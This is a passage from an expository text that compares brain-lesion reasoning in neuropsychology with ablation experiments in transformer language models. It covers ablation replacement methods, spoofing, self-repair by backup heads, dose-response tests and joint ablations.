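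This is probably because regular words share patterns, so practice on "mint" also improves "hint" and "lint", whereas "pint" benefits little from practice on similarly spelled words. When few units remain, practice tunes them to the patterns that reduce the most errors, and a rare exception contributes too little to the total error to have much influence. A small disadvantage for exceptions just after the damage therefore grows into a large one.

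The network produced this pattern of errors even though it never had two routes. On the dual-route model, the same pattern means that a patient has lost the lexical route and kept the rules. A dissociation that looks like the loss of a component may therefore come largely from how a single damaged component recovered.

In their 2006 paper, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph used a network whose sound units also received input representing a word's meaning. Weakening this input, without any retraining, produced surface dyslexia. They then restored the input, damaged the route from spelling to sound, and retrained the network for 200 epochs. After mild damage, it read 83% to 97% of real words correctly, depending on the type, but only 47% of invented words, down from 93% before the damage. After severe damage, it read 20% to 40% of real words and no invented ones. This is the pattern of phonological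 dyslexia. Input from meaning can help the network read real words but not invented ones, which have no meaning.

Retraining adds no units and no connections, so in Coltheart's terms no new box or arrow appears. But it makes some of the surviving connections stronger than they were before the damage, which no lesion could do. Caramazza's equation, M* = M + L, then needs a third term:

M* = M + L + R

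Here R stands for everything the system has learned since the damage. L can still be a pure loss, as subtractivity requires, but a patient's performance also depends on R, and the researcher usually has no independent measurement of R. An experimenter who ablates part of a language model can keep R at zero by not retraining the model, although later components may still offset some of the loss through self-repair.

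The size of R in people is less certain. The simulations assume that patients relearn in much the same way as they first learned, and from a similar mixture of words. They predict that someone who ends up with surface dyslexia after a stroke should at first read all kinds of words badly, then make a growing proportion of regular errors while recovering. Testing this prediction would require detailed reading tests from the first weeks after a stroke, which are scarce. Surface dyslexia is also strongly associated with loss of word meaning, so Welbourne and Lambon Ralph do not claim that every case arises from relearning in a single route.

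When damage comes before learning, as in a developmental disorder, the whole system develops around it, and there may never have been a normal system to subtract from. In 2002 Michael Thomas and Annette Karmiloff-Smith trained networks to form the past tense of verbs, damaging some before training and others after. Early damage produced a larger gap between regular and irregular verbs, and they concluded that developmental disorders are essentially different from the effects of adult brain damage. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph later found almost no difference between early and late damage in their reading network, provided that the "adult" version could retrain afterwards. This may not hold for other tasks or for older brains. In *Ageing, Plasticity, and Cognitive Reserve in Connectionist Networks* (2008), Thomas found that simulated ageing made a past-tense network less able to recover. Development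 around a deficit also complicates the argument about words and faces. In *Intact word processing in developmental prosopagnosia* (2017), Burns, Bennetts and colleagues found that people with a developmental form of prosopagnosia processed words normally. That seems to favour separate mechanisms, but these people's brains may have organised reading differently because they never learned to recognise faces in the usual way.

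## Removing a component from a neural network

A language model's weights stay frozen after an ablation, so a researcher doesn't have to allow for relearning. The researcher can run the same prompt through the intact and ablated networks and attribute any difference to the ablation. Neuropsychologists, however, rarely have a patient's scores from before the stroke, and a patient may do better on a second test simply from practice.

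Controls are also easier to arrange. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used prompts of repeated letters to pick out eight attention heads in Pythia-410M, a small language model. They then gave the model sixteen short reports and asked which of two states, such as an item being open or closed, more of the reports supported. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while ablating random sets of eight heads from the same layers lowered it by only 0.8. This makes it unlikely that the harm came merely from losing eight heads.

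### Crediting a component with the drop

Suppose the logit difference between a correct and an incorrect answer is 3 and falls to 1 when a researcher ablates one head. The researcher can conclude that the head contributed 2 only if every later component still contributes what it did before (locality) and the ablation adds nothing new to the network.

Li and his co-authors write out what this conclusion leaves aside. Let *y* be the intact logit difference and *s* the head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to *y*:

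*y* after ablation = *y* − *s* + ξ

Here ξ (xi) stands for everything else that changes. The equation always holds because ξ is defined as whatever is left over. But the drop equals the head's direct effect only if ξ is zero. If the head directly adds 2 to the logit difference and the difference falls by only 0.5, then ξ is 1.5. If the difference falls by 3 instead, ξ is −1.

ξ need not be small even when the weights are frozen, because later heads and MLPs still respond to the altered residual stream, sometimes with self-repair. The network also rescales the stream before computing the logits, so even the last step is not simple addition. The drop correctly measures the total effect of the intervention, and is misleading only when the researcher treats it as the head's normal contribution.

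### No value means "absent"

Ablation has another problem, which has no exact equivalent in brains. A dead neuron sends no signals, but *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. An ablation has to write something in its place, and later layers process zero like any other number. (Ablation can be a poor imitation of brain damage too: Delahunt, Maia and Kutz (2018), in *Built to Last*, found that it affected a simulated moth's sense of smell differently from more realistic injuries.)

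Four kinds of replacement are common. To compare them, it helps to split a component's output on an input *x* into its average over many inputs, μ, and its deviation from that average on this input, δ(*x*):

A(*x*) = μ + δ(*x*)

| Method | Replacement value | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | μ | Whatever is the same for all inputs |
| Noise ablation | μ + δ(*x*) + ε, where ε is random | The constant part, and a blurred version of the information about the current input |
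| Resample ablation | μ + δ(*x*′), where *x*′ is another input | The constant part, and variation of a normal kind that belongs to the wrong input |

Noise ablation leaves some information about the current input in the replacement, so it is not strictly an ablation. The same is true of counterfactual ablation, a version of resampling in which *x*′ is an edited copy of *x*. For example, if the researcher changes only the names in a sentence, the replacement still carries information about the rest of the sentence.

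The constant part of a component's output can be essential. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections matters only because it carries each character's position to an attention head. Positions are the same for every string, so the connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which preserves this information, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it.

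Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit and had given three search algorithms lower scores for missing it. But the algorithms relied on resampling or approximations to it. When Miller and his colleagues compared their results with the circuit that is correct under resampling, all three algorithms could recover that circuit perfectly.

Zero ablation can give a different answer from mean or resample ablation, and both answers are right because the methods test different things. Zero ablation tests whether the network needs anything at all from a component, while mean and resample ablation test whether it needs the information that differs between the inputs in the study. In a task where the network has to choose between two names, zero ablation would therefore include the mechanism that determines that the next word should be a name. Mean ablation would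 tend to leave it out, because the next word should be a name for every input.

### A failure that the ablation creates

An ablation can also cause a failure that has nothing to do with lost information. Suppose a component's output, *a*, is always between 4 and 6, with an average of 5. A later unit computes

3 × ReLU(4 − *a*)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Since *a* is never below 4, the unit outputs 0 on every normal input.

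| Condition | *a* | Output of the later unit |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 to 6 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | 0 |
| Resample ablation | 4 to 6 | 0 |
| Noise of −2 added to an output of 5 | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

If the 12 pushes the network towards a wrong answer, zero ablation will make the component look important for the task. But in normal operation the unit contributes nothing, whether the component outputs 4, 5 or 6. Setting the component to zero caused the failure, so crediting the component with preventing it would be like calling Gregory's missing resistor a howl suppressor.

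The ablation adds nothing to the architecture, because the unit and its connections were already there. But it is not a pure removal, because it feeds the unit a value that the component never produces. Jonas and Kording's lesions had the same flaw, because they forced each transistor permanently on.

Mean ablation can fail in a similar way. Suppose the component's output, *a*, is always 4 or 6, and two later units together compute ReLU(*a* − 4) − 2 × ReLU(*a* − 5). The result is 0 when *a* is 4 or 6, but 1 when *a* is replaced by its mean of 5. Resampling would avoid this error because it only uses values that really occur, but the resampled value may conflict with values elsewhere in the network. If one component carries "Germany" from another prompt while all the others still carry "France", later layers receive a combination that no real prompt would produce.

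### Deletion and spoofing

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the harm done by an ablation into two parts. One is deletion, the loss of information about the current input that later computation needs, and only this part shows what the component normally contributes. The other is spoofing, in which the replacement value passes on misleading information, so that the network may respond as it would to a different input, or in a way it never did in training.

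They illustrate the difference with a network that has two equally common inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. In a slightly altered version of their example, the intact network gives the right label a 99% probability. The loss below is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the ablated network's probabilities are from the intact network's.

| What later layers receive | Probability of the right label | Loss |
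|---|---|---|
| The normal value | 99% | 0 |
| A value that favours neither input | 50% | 0.64 |
| The value for the other input | 1% | 4.50 |

A network that has only lost the information should be undecided, as in the middle row. Resampling never produces that result. It picks the right input half the time, which does no harm, and the wrong one otherwise, so the average loss is 2.25.

Li and Janson therefore propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with whichever constant does the least harm on average:

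*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of loss(M(*x*; *a*), M(*x*))

M(*x*) is the intact network's output, and M(*x*; *a*) is its output when the component is fixed at *a*. In the example above, *a*\* is the value at which the network's output favors no answer over the others.

No ablation that ignores the current input can have a lower loss than ablating with *a*\*, the constant that gives the lowest loss. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, so neither can have a lower loss. Resampling uses many constants, picked without regard to the current input, so its loss is the average of their losses, which can't be lower than the loss from *a*\*.

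The proof also gives a way to measure spoofing. The optimal constant carries no information about the current input, so it deletes as much as zero, mean or resample ablation does. If one of those methods has a higher loss than the optimal constant, the excess must come from the value it inserted. In the example, the excess for resampling is 2.25 − 0.64 = 1.61, so spoofing causes more than two thirds of the harm done by resampling.

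The loss that remains under optimal ablation can include more than the effect of deleting information. If a component normally supplies strong and exact information, there may be no value that means "unknown", and even the best constant will give the rest of the network some false information. Li and Janson also acknowledge the opposite risk, that a constant chosen for good performance might activate a mechanism the intact network doesn't use for the task, making the component look less important than it is. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. That may be too optimistic, given how much redundancy researchers have found in networks.

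### How large the difference is

Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, one at a time, on Chen and colleagues' two-name task, in which Tom hands the ball to Anna.

| Method | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
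| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, about 89% of the harm from zero ablation and 67% of the harm from mean ablation was spoofing. These figures may be too low, because Li and Janson searched for each constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean, and may not have found the best one. A better constant would raise the share due to spoofing.

Counterfactual ablation looks almost as good as optimal ablation for the median component, but its average loss is more than eight times as high. It presumably does much more harm than optimal ablation for a minority of components, which may well be the ones that matter most for the task.

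The choice of ablation method also affects which components look important. Li and Janson ranked the components by loss under each method and compared these rankings with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best of the older methods. The correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation and about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, but only 0.59 for zero ablation.

Noise can make a function harder to locate. In a well-known method for finding where a model stores facts, researchers add noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower" in a prompt about its location, then restore parts of the network one at a time to see which bring back the answer "Paris". Li and Janson compared adding noise with replacing the subject with an optimal constant in the larger GPT-2 XL. With noise, restoring the best group of five attention layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability,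 and groups in the middle of the network recovered 7.0% on average. With the optimal constant, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%, which points much more clearly to a few late layers.

### When the choice of method changes the conclusion

Some conclusions hold up whichever replacement researchers use. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to make every sum one too high. Ablating a certain set of heads returned the model to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value tailored to each problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the drops in accuracy from zero and mean ablation across pairs of tasks and found a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLPs, and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits made of neurons.

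These experiments removed the parts thought to matter. Researchers also keep a circuit and ablate everything else to see whether the circuit is enough by itself. The results of this test depend much more on what replaces the ablated parts, perhaps because most of the network is replaced at once. In *Through the Looking Glass*, zero, mean and resample ablation of the important components gave results within seven percentage points of each other. When only those components remained, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases under zero ablation and in 3% under resampling.

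Zero ablation gives the higher figure for a reason unrelated to the circuit. Some of the deleted components normally weaken the prediction, so deleting them can make it stronger than in the intact model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives an example from a Llama model with about three billion parameters. The model kept 69.9% of its accuracy when zeros replaced all heads outside one set, yet removing that set reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. The set was nearly sufficient but hardly necessary, which could be because other heads do the same job or because zeroing the other heads removed some that interfered.

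Even a well-studied circuit can pass or fail depending on how it is tested. The best-known circuit for the two-name task in GPT-2 small originally recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and his colleagues tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods and got scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, and below 0%, meaning that it prefers the wrong name. They argue that other methods might have led the original researchers to a different circuit.

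Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, show how much the circuits themselves can change. They searched a small Llama model for the connections it uses to complete a range of years, where the second year has to be later than the first. Their results include these circuits, all found with the same basic method:

| Replacement value | How the search combined scores across prompts | Connections | Shared with the top row |
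|---|---|---|---|
| One mean for all positions | Sum | 28 | 28 |
| Activation from an altered prompt | Sum | 16 | 16 |
| Separate mean for each position | Sum | 33 | 14 |
| Activation from an altered prompt | Median | 10 | 3 |

(The last column follows from the sizes and overlaps that they report.)

Switching the replacement value from a mean to a value from an altered prompt made the circuit smaller but added nothing to it, and on a grammar task the same switch changed only one of 25 connections. But computing the mean separately for each position replaced half of the circuit, and changing how the search combined scores also had a large effect. The replacement value is therefore only one of several choices that can determine which circuit a search finds. The researchers recommend repeating a search with different interventions.

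The choice of replacement can also lead researchers to pick the worse of two circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took known circuits and swapped some of their connections for others to make many circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output matched the intact model's, then checked on new prompts which circuit in each pair better reproduced the model's behaviour. In GPT-2, on a similar task involving years, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs under resampling, 6.2% under mean ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. In the pairs where zero ablation led to the wrong choice, the chosen circuit's accuracy was on average 25.5 points lower than the other's.

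Mean ablation sometimes does worse than zero ablation. On the two-name task, it favoured the worse circuit in 24.7% of pairs, compared with 19.5% for zero ablation. Resampling had an advantage in this experiment because Geng and his colleagues used it in the final check on new prompts.

They blame what they call context distortion, a failure of locality in which the circuit's components still follow their usual rules but behave differently because their inputs have been replaced. To test this, they selected 100 pairs in which the score consistently favoured the worse circuit and restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, including 49 of the 50 in which the replacements had come from resampling. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically those leading into a single component.

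They tried up to 50 random restorations for each pair, so luck may account for some of the reversals, although each reversal had to hold on new prompts. The success with resampled values is the most telling result, because each value came from a real prompt and was normal in itself but did not fit the prompt that the circuit was processing.

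## Why other components compensate for an ablated one

When a researcher ablates an attention head, the network's score often falls by less than the head had contributed, because later components change their output and compensate for part of the drop. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. It resembles a patient's recovery but happens within a single run of the network.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

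Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while working out how GPT-2 small performs the two-name task, also known as indirect object identification, in which Tom's name appears twice and the right answer is "Anna". Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the network's 144 attention heads, which work roughly as follows:

- Some heads detect that "Tom" has already appeared.
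- Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "Tom".
- Three heads, the name movers, then attend mostly to "Anna" and copy that name to the output.

Two further heads, the negative name movers, work against the name movers. They also attend to "Anna", but they lower its score.

On average, GPT-2 small gives the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about other people. Although these heads normally copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads were now copying it. The researchers picked out the eight with the largest direct effect after the ablation and called them backup name movers. In the intact network, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, two had copied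 both names equally, and two had favoured the wrong name.

A researcher who relied on this ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

### Six points or three

Self-repair is the gap between two measures of the same component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as:

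self-repair = change in the score − change in the ablated component's direct effect

Suppose a network's score is the sum of two contributions. A core component adds 6, and a later component subtracts 2. When a researcher ablates the core component, the later one adds 1 instead.

| | Core | Later component | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Core ablated | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Change | −6 | +3 | −3 |

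Self-repair is −3 − (−6) = 3, so the later component has made up half of the loss.

The 6 is the core's direct effect, which is how much the core itself was adding to the score in the intact network. The 3 is the size of its total effect, which is how much the score drops without the core once everything after it has responded. Someone who wants to stop a behaviour by disabling the core needs to know the 3, while someone who wants to know what the core was writing needs the 6, though even the 6 leaves out whatever the core supplies for later components to use.

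### Opposition that eases off

Self-repair does not require dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 32-layer language model with about 7 billion parameters, trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention layers by replacing their activations with those from other prompts. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the model's preferred answer. They named the effect after the Hydra, a monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

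Late MLPs compensated too, but without taking over the ablated layer's function. In the intact model they lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the researchers ablated the attention layer that supported that answer. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. When the researchers ablated attention layer 23, nearly all of the response came from the MLPs.

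McGrath and colleagues use two toy rules to show why the total effect alone cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose a component normally contributes 6. Under the first rule, a later component always cancels whatever it receives, so the output is 6 − 6 = 0 before the ablation and 0 − 0 = 0 after it. Under the second, the later component does nothing unless the 6 is missing, in which case it supplies it, so the output is 6 both times. The ablation leaves the output unchanged in both cases, although the later component was active before the ablation only under the first rule.

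There is good evidence that some heads in GPT-2 small oppose other components even when nothing has been ablated. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, a negative name mover. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the network tend to predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounted for 76.9% of the head's influence on the network's predictions in ordinary text, so the head clearly does not exist to cope with ablations.

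Suppression by the negative heads also explains part of the repair in the two-name task. The name movers predict "Anna", a name already in the sentence, so the negative heads suppress it. Without the name movers, the negative heads have little to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's direct effect before and after the ablation, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

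The backup heads, by contrast, attend to "Anna" more when the name movers are gone than when the name movers are copying it, and they then copy the name themselves. McDougall and colleagues could not fully explain what the backups respond to. Removing the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Anna" had little effect on most of them.

Rushing and Nanda found single neurons that oppose attention heads. They ablated individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary text rather than a special task. For one head in Llama-7B, they looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. On more than 40% of them, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP made up for at least a tenth of that effect. Many of the neurons that compensated most had been opposing the head and opposed it less after the ablation. Which neurons compensated varied with the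 text. For a head in the much smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

### Repair by division

Some self-repair needs no response from any head or neuron. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. An important head usually pushes the stream in much the same direction as other components do, so the stream shrinks when a researcher removes that head. The network then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that is left. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no other component responds, Rushing and Nanda show that:

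change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. It would have fallen by 0.5 if the divisor had stayed the same, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets 0.19, or 38% of the head's direct effect. For one head in Pythia-160M, again on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, S/S′ was above 1 in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

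Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to count values below 0% as 0% and values above 100% as 100%. Elsewhere they describe it as 30% of self-repair, which would usually be a smaller amount. For instance, if self-repair restored half of a head's direct effect, 30% of the repair would be 15% of that effect.

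They concluded more broadly that self-repair is common in later layers but incomplete and erratic. The amount of self-repair for a single head varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes it more than made up for the head's removal, so the model did better without the head. They doubted that one mechanism could explain all of it.

### Ablation as a dose

A backup component might stay inactive until damage activates it, or it might always respond to the strength of an earlier signal. An ordinary ablation cannot distinguish these possibilities because it compares only two conditions, with the signal and without it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore tested conditions in between.

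They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict, and the researchers called these neurons the core. Suppose a core neuron has the value *a* on the current statement, and *m* is the midpoint between *a* and its value on the partner. Setting the neuron to a value *v* then amounts to a dose of:

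λ = (*v* − *m*) / (*a* − *m*)

A dose of 1 is the normal value. A dose of 0 favours neither verdict, and a dose of −1 is the partner's value.

On this scale, a standard ablation can land far from 0, the dose that removes the signal. If the neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the false partner, the midpoint is 4, and zero ablation gives a dose of (0 − 4) / (5 − 4) = −4. This reverses the signal instead of removing it, and makes it four times as strong as the signal the false statement produces. Mean ablation usually gives a dose closer to 0, but for one of the name movers in GPT-2 small, the dose was outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompts.

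Ahmad and colleagues then set the core to various doses and measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict. To do this, they replaced the component's activation with its value on the partner statement, under the matching dose, and recorded how far the verdict's margin fell. The results roughly followed a straight line:

*E* = own + γλ

Here *E* is the component's contribution, "own" is what it contributes when the core is neutral, and γ (gamma) is the strength of its response to the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes less when the core's signal is stronger, and one with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. One counterweight in the Mistral model has a γ of −0.40. On the fitted line, it contributes −0.79 in normal operation, −0.39 when the core is neutral, and about zero when the core's signal is fully reversed.

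In the example with 6 and 3, the later component fits this law if its own contribution is 1 and γ is −3. A half dose separates a component of this kind from one that switches on only when the signal has gone:

| Dose | Counterweight (1 − 3λ) | Component with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 0 | +1 | +1 |

Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at the half doses. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in the new results, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but not that it is exactly linear, since a slightly curved line predicted the half-dose results better. The measurements are also averages over hundreds of prompts, so a component that switched on abruptly at a different dose for each prompt could look gradual too.

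Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. A reliably nonzero γ shows that a component responds to the core, but not that its response is linear. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers selected components whose output raises or lowers the scores of words about truth and falsity.

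The law holds only for doses between −1 and 1, the range that the statements produce. Beyond that range the response levels off, so the fitted line cannot predict the effect of a zero ablation that delivers a dose of −4.

### The backups reconsidered

Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to the two-name task. Other researchers had chosen both this task and the heads. Ahmad and colleagues took two of the three name movers as the core and made each sentence's partner by swapping its names. Ten of the heads they examined come late enough in the network for the core to influence them. Seven of the ten followed the law, all as counterweights. The strongest was the copy-suppression head, with a γ of −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next strongest. Five of the others were heads they list as backups.

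Two of the remaining three showed no measurable response. The third, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. This response depended on the core largely through the copy-suppression head, and it became nearly straight when the researchers controlled that head as well.

The network's weights also suggest that these links exist before any ablation. In the true-or-false models, Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream with the directions that each later component reads. γ tended to be larger when the directions matched more closely, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The comparison doesn't require running the network, but it can't predict whether a component will be a counterweight or a relay.

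They conclude that self-repair, in the cases they studied, is the release of a link that was active all along. This seems right for copy suppression, which operates constantly on ordinary text, but it is less certain for self-repair in general. They tested only one kind of verdict and one circuit, and they acknowledge that a component elsewhere might have no link to the core in the intact network and become active only under ablation.

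Ahmad and colleagues found that a change in the normalisation divisor could explain at most 4.5% of the response of three counterweights, one in each of three models, and at most 0.6% within the normal range of doses. Rushing and Nanda's figure was about 30%, but the two studies measured different things. Rushing and Nanda removed a head's normal output, which tends to shrink the stream, whereas Ahmad and colleagues substituted the partner's value, or an exaggerated version of it, which can leave the stream as large as before or larger.

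The two studies also measured different quantities. Rushing and Nanda measured how much of the lost score normalisation restored, and normalisation magnifies the contributions of all the surviving components together. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much of one component's change normalisation could explain. Multiplying a contribution of −2 by 1.02 gives −2.04, but no positive multiplier can turn it into +1. So the 4.5% doesn't contradict the 30%, and Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not carry over to deletion.

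### Removing several components together

Researchers can also study compensation by removing the components that compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, set the three name movers to zero, which changed the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. When they removed the eight backups as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

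They used this to find backup heads. For every head, they compared the effect of ablating it in the intact network with the effect of ablating it after the name movers were removed, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. To check whether any comparable damage would work as well, they removed other sets of three heads that disturbed the network about as much, and the figure fell to around 40%, which is worse than chance.

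They also removed the name movers while keeping the outputs of the heads they had found fixed at their original values. This time the logit difference fell sharply, which shows that the change in those heads had been sustaining the behaviour.

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on any measure that considers only its activity in the intact network, its local influence on the output and the effect of removing it alone. This can be true even if the backups are already active, as Ahmad and colleagues describe them. A head with an own contribution of 1 and a γ of −1 contributes 1 − 1 = 0 in normal operation, so removing it does nothing. But a working link is holding it at zero, and lowering the core's dose to 0.9 would raise its contribution to 0.1, whereas a true switch would stay at zero.

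Joint ablations add something to the example with 6 and 3 too. The table assumes that removing a component sets its contribution to zero.

| Removed | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | |
| Core | 1 | −3 |
| Counterweight | 6 | +2 |
| Both | 0 | −4 |

The changes from removing each component separately add up to −1 point, but removing both together causes a drop of 4 points. The 3-point difference is the interaction between the two components. Here it equals the self-repair exactly, because only the counterweight responds.

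The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's gains among its members, reduces such a table to one number per component. It is the average amount the score falls when a researcher removes that component, taken over every possible order of removing the components. Removing the core lowers the score by 3 if it goes first and by 6 if it goes after the counterweight, so its Shapley value is 4.5. Removing the counterweight raises the score by 2 if it goes first and lowers it by 1 if it goes after the core, so its Shapley value is −0.5. The Shapley values add up to 4, the intact network's score, but the effects of single ablations generally don't add up to that score.

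Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag argued for this approach in 2022, after lesioning a small network that played an arcade game. They found that removing one element at a time gave a biased picture of what each contributed, and that removing several together revealed details that single lesions missed.

A Shapley value gives a dormant backup some credit, which single ablation never does. But we can't answer either of the earlier questions with the core's 4.5, because it averages the core's importance across different states of damage. The counterweight's −0.5 also doesn't show that its contribution changes sign. The full table is more informative when it is feasible to compute, but for all the heads of GPT-2 small it would cover 2^144 combinations. In practice a researcher has to sample some of the orders or ask a narrower question, as Gong and colleagues did.

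### Recovery in undamaged networks

If self-repair comes from ordinary processing, something similar should happen in networks that nobody has ablated. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only intact sequences, and then damaged the inputs by deleting or replacing some of the numbers. The networks still often gave the right answer. Five pretrained language models could also often answer questions with missing, substituted or misspelled words.

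To find out where the recovery took place, Garg and Beck ran a network on a damaged sequence and restored its activations, one position at a time, to their values from a run on the intact sequence. In the first layer of their ten-layer network, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring an undamaged position had the larger effect. The recovery did not rely on any one group of heads, since ablating all eight heads in a single layer left accuracy, on average, close to its usual level.

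A network could get half its answers right with 40% of the numbers corrupted, and further training on moderately damaged sequences raised that limit to 90%. Training on damage therefore increased the network's tolerance but was not necessary for it, which fits the earlier finding that self-repair does not depend on dropout.

Garg and Beck consider this recovery related to self-repair but distinct from it. A damaged input leaves every component in place, and they did not show that the same heads or neurons produce both the recovery and self-repair. Their results show that a network can tolerate missing information without being trained to, so self-repair is not evidence that networks have special machinery for surviving ablation.

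Rushing and Nanda suggest that this may happen because many layers refine a draft answer in the residual stream. On their hypothesis, several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one does it and leaves a signal that it is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead.

The backup name movers fit this description. They sometimes copy names in ordinary text without any ablation. They also start copying them in the two-name task if a researcher gives them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But the hypothesis does not cover every head, since Rushing and Nanda's impression is that other components do not compensate for some basic kinds, such as heads that attend to the previous token.

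### Subtractivity and transparency

Self-repair does not violate subtractivity, because the weights stay frozen and every component and connection that responds to an ablation was already there. This would be true even of a backup component that had never been active before the ablation.

Compensation can undermine transparency, however, because locality fails. How misleading the drop in the score is depends on whether the later component responds gradually or like a switch. If the later component in the example is a counterweight, then in the intact network the core added 6 directly and took away 3 by pushing the counterweight from +1 to −2. The total effect of 3 correctly measures the core's net influence in normal operation. If the later component switches on only when the core is gone, the 3 depends on a response that never occurs in normal operation.

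A researcher can find out which of these is true of a network by weakening the core in steps, whereas a neuropsychologist studying a stroke can observe only one level of damage and cannot choose it.

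## Patches that activate pathways normal inputs leave silent

Self-repair can make a component look less important than it is, whereas activation patching can make a component look responsible for something it doesn't do. A patch may produce the answer the researcher predicted, but through a part of the network that no ordinary input activates. The experiment then appears to succeed without showing how the network normally reaches that answer.

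Zero ablation can also activate a silent unit. Patching can do the same even though its values come from real inputs, because those values may form a combination that no real input would produce.

### Leaving the natural range

A network's natural range is the set of internal states it reaches on ordinary inputs without intervention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use simple geometry to show how a patch can leave it. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and all its natural activations for some class of input lie on or inside a circle of radius *r*. One activation is at the right-hand edge, at (*r*, 0) from the centre, and another is at the top, at (0, *r*). If a researcher keeps the first number of one and the second number of the other, the result is (*r*, *r*). Its distance from the centre is

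√(*r*² + *r*²) = *r*√2

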